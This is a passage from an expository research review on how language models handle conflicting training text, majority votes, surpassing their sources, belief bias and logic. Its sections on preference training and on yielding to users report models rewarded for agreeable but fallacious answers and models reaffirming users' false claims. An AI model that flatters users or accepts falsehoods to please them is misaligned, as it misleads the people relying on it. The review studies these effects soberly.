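To test whether models behave like this, Betz and Richardson trained 120 small models from scratch, each on texts by a different group of simulated authors. The texts were in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations that can be read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the names and wrote only what followed from it. The authors often wrote out inferences, for example that a is taller than b, that b is taller than c, and then that a is taller than c.

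The groups had 5, 15 or 25 authors, and between none and three quarters of the ranking was common knowledge within a group. In half the groups, authors could compare only items fairly close together in their rankings, so readers had to infer the rest. Each group produced 101,000 texts. To measure a model's degree of belief, Betz and Richardson hid the relation in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to "taller".

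Where more than two thirds of the authors had a view they could state, the models' beliefs were typically within 10 to 15 percentage points of the vote shares. Where none of them did, the researchers counted the vote as 50%, and the models' beliefs were typically 34 to 44 points away from that. Some of this gap may come from sound inference from other sentences, and some from guesswork. Most of the models were also more confident overall than the vote shares warranted. Frequency matching therefore described the models well only on subjects the texts covered.

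The models contradicted themselves, and the worst violated about one in five of the sampled constraints, all of the form "if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c". Models trained on texts by authors whose collective vote violated more constraints tended to violate more themselves, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that the vote shares caused the inconsistency, since they see no other explanation. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so other causes probably contributed.

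In the second half of the experiment, the models trained on their own writing. At each of 600 steps, a model received 200 prompts made from statements it strongly believed and wrote five continuations of each. The program kept sentences from the texts the model had rated most probable and trained the model on those sentences. No one checked them for consistency.

Even so, contradictions became much rarer. Among models trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed a lot and could state only close comparisons, the share of violated constraints fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. Contradictions probably fell because the models had learned to draw conclusions as well as repeat claims. When a model continued from its own beliefs, it sometimes derived a sentence it had given a low probability, and training on that sentence raised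 the probability. Betz and Richardson compare this to reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of adjusting beliefs until they fit together.

This result weakens the sceptic's assumption that popularity determines a model's answer when logic can't. In the example with three authors, any consistent ranking must reject at least one claim that two thirds of them accept, so a model that becomes consistent about such cases can't follow the majority on every claim. But the experiment included no true ranking, so it can't show whether the models moved towards the truth or just settled on one of many consistent opinions.

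*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), a follow-up, used the same artificial language and also tested whether the models' degrees of belief obeyed the laws of probability. The added test matters because the earlier measure counts some coherent beliefs as violations. After pretraining, the models failed the combined test of coherence and consistency, even though their training texts were consistent. Training them on their own writing improved both coherence and consistency.

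### Tests in natural language

These are early results from a language with no "and", "all" or "perhaps". Betz and Richardson leave open whether the same mechanism explains why models trained on ordinary text contradict themselves. One of their examples suggests that it can't explain every case. The language model XLM-RoBERTa put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Hardly anyone writes that Paris is north of Warsaw, so the contradiction probably didn't come from combining authors who were each consistent but disagreed with one another.

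Later work has tested parts of the account in English. The experiments with invented biographies support frequency matching for single facts, but they didn't involve sets of three or more statements that conflict only in combination. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tried a related form of self-training on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. The model wrote claims, then wrote others that each claim would imply or rule out. It also estimated how likely each claim was to be true. A program then chose the most probable combination of true and false labels consistent with those relationships, and the researchers trained the model on the result.

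For example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to "country music originated in the United Kingdom" but only 20% to "the United Kingdom is famous for country music", and classifies the second claim as following from the first. Calling the first true and the second false would score highest, at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, but it breaks the implication. Calling both true scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and calling both false scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The program therefore rejects both claims, although the model on its own rated the first more likely true than false.

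On a set of claims about people, places and other subjects, the method raised the model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached 77.5%, so that step accounted for about half of the gain. Unlike the simulated authors' models, this model had outside help in enforcing consistency. Akyürek and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than the number of contradictions left. Their result shows that something like the second half of Betz and Richardson's experiment can work in English, but it doesn't show that majority inconsistencies were the problem.

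*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) has since offered a theoretical account that connects several methods of this kind. It argues that training a model on its own output and having copies of a model debate each other both push towards coherence. It uses "coherence" more loosely than probability theory does, in a sense closely related to how well a model's answers in different contexts predict one another.

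### Style, sources and repetition

When two claims are about equally common, small differences can determine which one a model produces. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham and colleagues looked for where in the network this happens. They converted each layer's state into a provisional prediction and compared models trained on conflicting biographies with models that weren't. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of both versions grew steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, certainty kept rising in the model without a conflict but fell in the other as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last layers.

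The researchers then strengthened the components that contributed most to the losing answer. This switched the output to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases with invented people, depending on the model, but in only 48% to 78% of cases with real subjects. They found no set of components that settled conflicts in general. It seems more likely that separate components retrieve each answer and the prompt determines which signal is stronger. If so, no central part of the network compares the evidence for the two claims, though the search was too coarse to rule one out.

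The style of the training text also affects which version of a fact the model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with each version in a different style. The model gave the higher probability to the version in newspaper style 64% of the time when the rival version read like a novel, and 61% of the time when it read like social media. It favoured correctly spelled versions over poorly spelled ones 60% of the time. The model still favoured newspaper style over novel style when the test sentences read like a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the question. Within one model family, larger models favoured newspaper style more.

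Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style because texts in that style tend to agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they attributed some biographies to made-up newspapers and varied how often other texts supported each newspaper. When two groups of newspapers had equal support, the model favoured neither. When one group had more support, the model favoured it even on new questions where no other text supported either group. The researchers also removed the advantage of newspaper style over novels by giving both styles equal support, and reversed it by supporting the novels nine times out of ten.

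The model had therefore learned something like a ranking of sources by reliability, which many methods for handling contradictions need. But it had based the ranking on how often each source agreed with other texts. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy if the other texts make independent mistakes, but a poor one if they copy from each other.

Copying causes similar trouble when the conflicting texts are in the prompt, such as when a model answers from search results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of documents that disagreed about an invented detail, such as a person's date of birth. They measured how far the models' probabilities shifted when each document named its source. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. In 11 of the 13 models, both kinds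 of institution had more influence than both kinds of individual.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. When a claim from a social media user appeared twice and the rival claim from a government agency appeared once, all 13 models favoured the social media claim. The repetition shifted their probabilities by 30 percentage points on average, even though both copies named the same user. Two documents from different users shifted them by 34 points. But when a single document named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government claim. So the number of copies mattered far more than the number of people making the claim.

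Schuster and colleagues next told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. They trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a document was repeated, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In a comparison between government documents and documents with no source, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept about 73% of the original preference for the government.

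The models in these tests had to answer without reasoning step by step, so current models that reason first may behave differently. The training result shows that developers can change how much repetition counts. Choosing which sources should count for more is harder, and Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend a ranking. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view.

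## When a model is more accurate than the texts it learned from

### Independent errors and shared errors

A model that matched the frequencies in its training text exactly would be right about as often as the text is. But sources that disagree can be more reliable together than any one of them is alone. Suppose five sources answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right about a given question is

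10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

A majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. With 101 such sources, it would be right about 98% of the time, because when errors are independent, more than half of that many sources are rarely wrong at once.

If the sources share the same errors, perhaps because four of them copied from the fifth, they are all right or all wrong, and the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Most real sources share some errors but not all. If everyone is wrong about the same fifth of the questions, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many sources there are. When most people are wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If five independent sources are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

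When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can be the most common even if far fewer than half of writers give it. If 20 of 100 writers give someone's correct birthplace and the other 80 each name a different wrong town, the correct town is the most common answer.

### Why plain imitation gets no benefit from the vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a model can't profit from this effect just by imitating its sources. They assume that each question is equally likely to reach any of the k sources, and that the model learns the resulting shares perfectly. Its answers are then like those of someone who picks a source at random each time and copies it. If the sources' average scores are R₁ to Rₖ, the model's expected score is

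(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. A model trained on sources that score 50, 60 and 70 will score 60.

To do better, the model has to give the most common answer more often than its share. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. In its usual form, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If the right answer has 60% and the wrong one 40%, a temperature of 0.5 gives the right answer 69%, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 98%. Close to zero, the model nearly always gives the answer that most of its sources would give, so sampling at low temperature works as a majority vote. (Voting on each question separately can still lead to majority inconsistencies.)

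Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat all its sources at a low enough temperature if and only if it would beat them by always choosing the most probable answer. A model can beat even a single source. If someone knows the answers but replies at random 30% of the time, the most probable answer is always the right one.

Researchers tested whether a model can outplay the people it learned from by training small language models on chess games from Lichess, written as lists of moves. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. The models received no board positions, rules or player ratings, and they forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both played at a rating of about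 1500. The third did not play better than the best players it learned from.

The gain came from a few moments in each game. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players blunder differently, so no single blunder is the most common move. To explain the third model's failure, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in the games that included stronger players. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, since they tested only three models. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model's ability to avoid human errors is not evidence that it could find solutions beyond any human expert.

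### Selecting and combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect "skill denoising" and add two other ways in which a model can outperform its sources. One is "skill selection", which relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. Each is right about 70% of an even mix of questions. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the doctor writes 90% of the text about medicine, a model that simply matches frequencies will be right

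0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%

of the time. It beats both of them without any vote. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that every source was equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two sources, a and b, can beat both in this way only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well a source does on a question, g is its share of the text on that question, and E means the average over all questions. In words, the better source on a question must tend to be the one that writes more about it. This can work even if every doctor has the same misconception about the law, provided that lawyers write enough of the text on the subject.

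"Skill generalization" means combining pieces of knowledge when no single source has them all. If one person writes that Ada's doctor is Ben, and another writes that Ben was born in Leeds, a model might work out that Ada's doctor was born in Leeds, which neither writer knew.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three with simulated experts writing about invented people and places. In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer, but it was only about as accurate as the experts when it sampled at temperature 1. Selection worked even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

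Combining facts was much harder. The researchers showed 80,000 examples to a model with 1 billion parameters, each joining two facts that a single expert knew. They then asked questions that joined facts from different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the facts in more ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right.

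This result matters most for logical knowledge because the birthplace of Ada's doctor follows from two statements that nobody had put together, whereas taking a vote among the texts still gives an answer that people had already written.

### Errors that follow a rule

When right and wrong answers are equally common, a majority vote cannot identify the right one. Krestnikov tested whether models learn to favour the right answer anyway, by training models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters on mathematical problems paired with correct and incorrect solutions.

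One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the incorrect solutions contained random mistakes, such as writing 2x + 11. In another, they contained coherent errors, which follow from the same false rule and so are consistent with each other. For example, a student who believes that a(b + c) = ab + c will make the same mistake on every problem of this sort, and here would get 2x + 5.

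Krestnikov's main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible false solutions).

The sum covers every false solution that the program generating the errors could have written. In the main set with random errors, this averaged about twelve per problem. Each problem in that set had one correct and one false solution, so pure frequency matching would again give 50%, regardless of how many forms the error could take.

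With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% for models with 86 million parameters, and 59.4% on a separate set of problems. Smaller models scored below 50% on the main set, partly because they also gave probability to false solutions that never appeared in training. The correct solution's share stayed above the baseline even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. It was 45% against a baseline of 33% with two errors for each correct solution, and 36% against 20% with four.

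When errors were coherent, the correct solution had no advantage in any of the main conditions, and models favored whichever solution was more common in training. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, small models rated the false solution more probable in 72% of cases, rising to 90% of cases when it produced 80%. Krestnikov found something similar with Wikipedia paragraphs in which "France" was always changed to "Japan" and "Paris" to "Tokyo". When true and altered paragraphs were equally common in training, models rated the true version more probable slightly less than half the time.

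Krestnikov then tested larger models, from 418 million parameters up, on problems that weren't in their training text.

| Errors in the training text | Share given to the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 96–99% |
| Random | 55–57% |
| One false rule | 49–51% |
| A pattern the model could learn | 43–45% |

In the last of these conditions, the size of the mistake depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn to predict which wrong answer would come up. When it depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share returned to just under 50%. Even with a share of 43%, the correct answer was still about twice as probable as the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers, which may only reflect these models' greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

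Earlier work overstated these effects because the usual test compares the correct solution with only one false solution. Suppose a mistake can take ten forms and the model hasn't learned which form goes with which problem. If it matches frequencies, it gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each mistake. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model gives the truth no advantage. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of such comparisons, and held 77.6% of the probability when Krestnikov counted only the one error in the training text. Compared with the correct solution's 59.0% share, these figures overstate the advantage over chance by a factor of three to four.

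Krestnikov relied on comparisons of this kind in the first version of the paper, and withdraws three of its claims in the current version. The first was that training filters out false systems more strongly the more complicated they are. Using two false rules instead of one raised the correct solution's win rate from 47% to 79%, but the share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second was that coherent errors push the correct solution below chance, which happened because the false solutions were shorter. The third was that the advantage over random errors appears at every model size. The experiments began from the idea that a correct rule stores many answers more compactly than a list of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov now treats this idea only as an interpretation.

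The one exception among the coherent errors was a rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. With this rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov can't explain why this rule did worse than the others, so it isn't clear which false rules training will leave uncorrected.

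A higher share also didn't make the models much more accurate than their training text. When they generated their most probable solutions, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems at 86 million parameters, only slightly more than the 50% of their training solutions that were correct. Those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger and trained on far more varied text. In the experiments, the correct solution beat random errors even when both were equally frequent, so popularity wasn't the only influence on the models. The correct solution probably won because the model could work it out from the problem, but a consistent false rule has the same advantage. A conspiracy theory whose claims fit together might therefore survive training better than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

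True statements can be unpredictable too. A model can't infer most people's birthdays from their names or jobs, so it can only memorise them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that pretraining produces models that make errors even if every statement in the training text is correct. The proof treats writing as a kind of classification, because a model that produced only valid statements would have to be able to tell them from invalid ones. Spelling has patterns that make this easy, but arbitrary facts have none, so a model can be less accurate about them than its texts are.

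### Predicting more than the writers knew

Besides people's answers, much text records things that people measured but did not understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, and a model trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it could work out when this would happen. Training would strengthen whatever inside the model worked this out, even though Brahe couldn't have done so himself.

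Some text contains information that its writers didn't choose, which is a good objection to the sceptical argument's second premise, that text records what people chose to say. Brahe chose to write about Mars, but the numbers in his journal depended on where the planet was. The same is true of published laboratory results and records of games between chess programs. To imitate the people who copied out those games, a model would have to play as well as the programs did.

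The page also cites AlphaGo, a program that learned from human games of Go and later beat the best players. That case is weaker evidence about imitation, because AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined who won.

The Brahe example shows that imitation sets no limit in principle, which is all the page claims for it. A real model might still not find the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted planets' paths even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the force of gravity on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should have needed very little help with this, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. The formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed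 from one sample of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

In reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. The original model cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and initially treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated, so it never formed an accurate map of space. Without one it couldn't calculate distances, which Newton's law requires. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the positions during training, so that small prediction errors did less damage. With a long record of past positions, their model fitted an ellipse to the orbit, much as Johannes Kepler had done with Brahe's data. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces.

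Both models could predict orbits, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show which theory a model has learned, if any. Liu and colleagues made simple, general changes, but they chose them knowing that in Newton's physics a planet's next position depends only on its immediate past. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that guidance.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to test whether a model can go beyond the texts it learned from is to train it only on text from before a discovery. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a *Nature* report on several attempts. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on material from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of experiments that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. When the researcher asked about the photoelectric effect, in which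 light knocks electrons out of metal, one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. But the model didn't develop this idea, and most of its other answers were failures that only sounded like old physics.

Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Another team's model had a cutoff of 1930 but could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents can carry wrong dates and digital copies can contain newer material. *Introducing talkie* gives a cleaner example, using a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. After seeing a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, models of this kind can write some correct new ones. They do far worse than models trained on the web, though they improve slowly as they get larger. Python didn't exist in 1930, so the models can't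 be writing correct programs by remembering popular ones.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models' failures to rediscover physics reflect a structural limit. Zahavy thinks the models can do deduction, which derives results from given premises, and induction, which finds general rules in many examples, but have no mechanism for abduction, which invents a new explanation. Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because he had very little data that called for it, or by deduction, which can't supply its own premises.

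The historical models fit this view, but they are too small compared with current models to establish it. Even if Zahavy is right, the limit applies to scientific invention rather than logical knowledge. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly carry out the deductions in Einstein's theory if given the premises. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that no one had proved before, but training on checkable answers probably contributed, so those results don't show what imitation can do by itself.

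### Repeating the answers in trusted texts

A more modest explanation of ordinary factual answers is that a model mostly repeats what it found in the kinds of text that proved reliable. A model asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true immediately answers yes, almost certainly without having checked the proof. It has learned which kinds of text tend to be right about such things, and those texts state that the theorem is true. Li and colleagues found a preference for newspaper style over novels, which fits this explanation because the model had learned that preference from how often sources agreed with one another.

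A model trained on contradictory text can still know more than any of the people who wrote that text. It draws on many texts, so some independent errors cancel, and it can rely on lawyers for law and doctors for medicine. It will tend to be more accurate than non-experts on most subjects and do badly where the texts it trusts share a mistake.

This account seems the better description of immediate answers to familiar questions. Abreu and colleagues' model could recall single facts almost perfectly, but it usually failed to combine two when it had to answer at once. The account works less well for questions that no text answers, such as where Ada's doctor was born, and for answers a model reaches by writing out its steps. In both cases, the answer can depend on the reasoning as well as on what someone once wrote, although the reasoning a model writes out sometimes isn't what produced its answer.

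A model that learns by imitation has the most difficulty with an error that every trusted text shares, because voting and selection would both preserve it. To correct the error, the model would need recorded observations that conflict with it, or other statements that imply it is false, and would have to draw the inference that the writers missed.

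## How human approval and human habits of thought affect a model's logic

### From pairwise ratings to a reward

Preference training can add errors that were not common in the training text. In its standard form, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. A program then assigns each answer a number, its reward, so that the rewards predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

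P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%.

Suppose a user writes that all flowers need water and roses need water, which proves that roses are flowers. One answer warmly agrees. The other says that roses are indeed flowers, but that this argument doesn't prove it, since cats need water too. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, the rewards fit best when the formula gives 0.6, which happens when

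r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The fallacious answer now has the higher reward. The reward doesn't show whether the raters missed the mistake or noticed it and liked the friendlier tone.

Next, the training program adjusts the model to increase its reward, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving far from the model it started with. Ideal training multiplies the odds that the model gives the fallacy rather than the correct answer by e^(0.41/β). If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving the fallacy 60% of the time with β = 1, which matches the raters, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Weakening the penalty therefore has an effect like lowering the sampling temperature, and can turn a narrow majority among raters into near certainty in the model.

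The same arithmetic favours the correct answer if 60% of raters prefer that one, so the effect on a model's logic depends on what raters reward. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues which found that human feedback and the models trained to predict it favour persuasive but untruthful answers. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody rated. If it has learned that agreement usually pleases people, it can reward agreement on subjects where no rater ever made a mistake. (A proof checker would reject the argument about roses however many people liked it.)

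### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Some of the raters may have accepted the argument about roses because roses are flowers. Psychologists call this habit belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) pairs that argument with another of the same form: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Both arguments are invalid, but the mistake is much easier to see in the second. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

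Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether language models share the human habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They wrote new syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave the same ones to people. The conclusions were believable, unbelievable or made of nonsense words. Both the people and the models, which in later versions of the study included GPT-3.5, were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. This was mostly because they called arguments valid when they believed the conclusion. On much easier inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, believability had no significant effect on either group's accuracy.

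The researchers also used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, someone must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards represent drinkers, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The language models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though for two of the five models the difference was only marginally significant. The models were generally more accurate than the human participants, who did not clearly beat chance.

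Newer models show much less belief bias on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and measured how much more accurate each model was when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, all of which judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly. The largest gap was 46.9 points, for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, but this probably has little to do with belief. That model recognised only 16% of the valid arguments because it called nearly everything invalid. The test counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so a model that called every argument invalid would appear biased, with a gap of 52 points given the number of arguments of each kind.

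A better measure compares valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) applies this measure to open models. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it correctly classified as valid every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false conclusion. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the figures were 99% and 93%. Qwen3-14B showed almost no bias when it wrote out its reasoning.

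Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. To find a direction that represents validity, they took the difference between a model's average state for arguments it labeled valid and its average state for those it labeled invalid. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using single statements that the model labeled true or false. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for unrelated distinctions, such as harmless against harmful, had a similarity to validity close to zero. Adding the truth direction to a model's state while it judged an argument could flip its judgment of validity. The models therefore seem to confuse the two ideas to some extent, rather than keep them apart and report the wrong one.

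Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the training text. People mostly write down valid arguments whose premises they think are true, so a model rarely sees a valid argument with a false conclusion. If so, the confusion comes from what people choose to write and would exist even without raters.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reasoned step by step often used the steps to justify the believable answer. They had at most 512 tokens to reason and answer, far fewer than reasoning models now use.

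The card puzzle is still harder for some models than syllogisms. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) compared arbitrary rules with rules about what people must do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood. All nine open models did better on the second kind. GPT-OSS-120B solved 100% of those problems but 70% of the arbitrary ones, which fewer than 10% of people usually solve. Many of the models' mistakes came from choosing the cards the rule mentions and overlooking the word "not", which people also do.

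### When following the rule is the mistake

Belief bias is an error when the question is whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because outside knowledge is irrelevant to that. In ordinary conversation, however, it can be a mistake to ignore common knowledge. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) gives an example with two premises: Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and she is not in Sweden. By the rule "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", she is in Stockholm, but most people who know that Stockholm is in Sweden would refuse to draw that conclusion.

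Chan and colleagues built 12,800 cases like this and matched each with a case where the rule works, for example by replacing Sweden with Germany. A model passed a pair only if it rejected the first conclusion and accepted the second, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o. Most had mediocre accuracy and tended to apply the rule too rigidly. The failures were associated with how familiar the models were with the facts, so some of them may have come from gaps in the models' knowledge of geography.

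These cases don't show that the rule is invalid. Once someone adds that Stockholm is in Sweden, the premises contradict each other and, in classical logic, imply both that Anne is in Stockholm and that she isn't. A model that answers "Stockholm" has made a valid inference but missed the contradiction. A sensible person would notice it and ask which premise is wrong, which is a problem of belief revision.

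In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) found the same rigidity in newer open models trained to reason at length. They wrote 200 problems, including some where textbook logic and everyday judgment disagree. For example, classical logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, so "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside." People generally reject this inference, but the reasoning models almost always accepted it. Conversely, people who hear "you may have cake or fruit" conclude that they may have cake, which standard systems of logic don't allow.

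When the researchers told the models to use common sense, all of them moved towards everyday judgments, but the two GPT-OSS models still gave the textbook answer about as often as the everyday one. Models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgment, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model. This suggests that later training caused much of the reasoning models' tendency to stick to textbook answers.

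This is a useful counterexample to the sceptical argument that models simply say what most people would say. It is weaker evidence that models know logic independently of people, because people also wrote the logic textbooks, and a model could have learned to prefer the textbooks' answers. The researchers also decided for themselves which inferences count as acceptable in everyday life, though they drew on earlier work in philosophy and linguistics.

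### Yielding to the user

A model may reason well on its own and still accept a false statement when a user insists on it. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a 2026 news article on a paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes tests of seven models in long conversations that repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again in the same conversation. Four of the models corrected all their errors when the researchers gave them a second chance. The newest of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

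More recent models have contradicted users' false beliefs on at least one familiar subject. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, all the models tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected all eleven myths, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. But the training text contains many rebuttals of these myths, so this is an easy test of whether a model can disagree with a user.

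The wording of a claim also matters. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), Du, Wastl and colleagues took 3,462 facts and stated a false alternative to each in 19 ways. A model might read that London is the capital of France, that someone's brother believes it is, or that the World Factbook says so. It then had to answer whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. For each model, they counted only the facts it had answered correctly without the false statement.

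Averaged over 16 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, the most persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that…"), formal language, appeals to authority and a tone suited to a small child (addressing the model as "sweetie"). Reports of someone else's belief and hedged claims were among the least persuasive. Some of this is reasonable, since an official source is better evidence than a relative's opinion. "Suppose that…" also worked well, but a model that accepts a supposition may simply be doing as it was asked. It is harder to see why talking to the model like a small child should make a claim more credible.

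Du and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In most cases, the tuned version followed the false claims less often than the original or about as often. Qwen3-8B was an exception and followed them 18 percentage points more often after tuning. So human approval can't be the only reason models follow false claims. A model that only predicts text also tends to go along with a false opening statement, just as it would continue a text arguing that the earth is flat.

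### "Proofs" of false theorems

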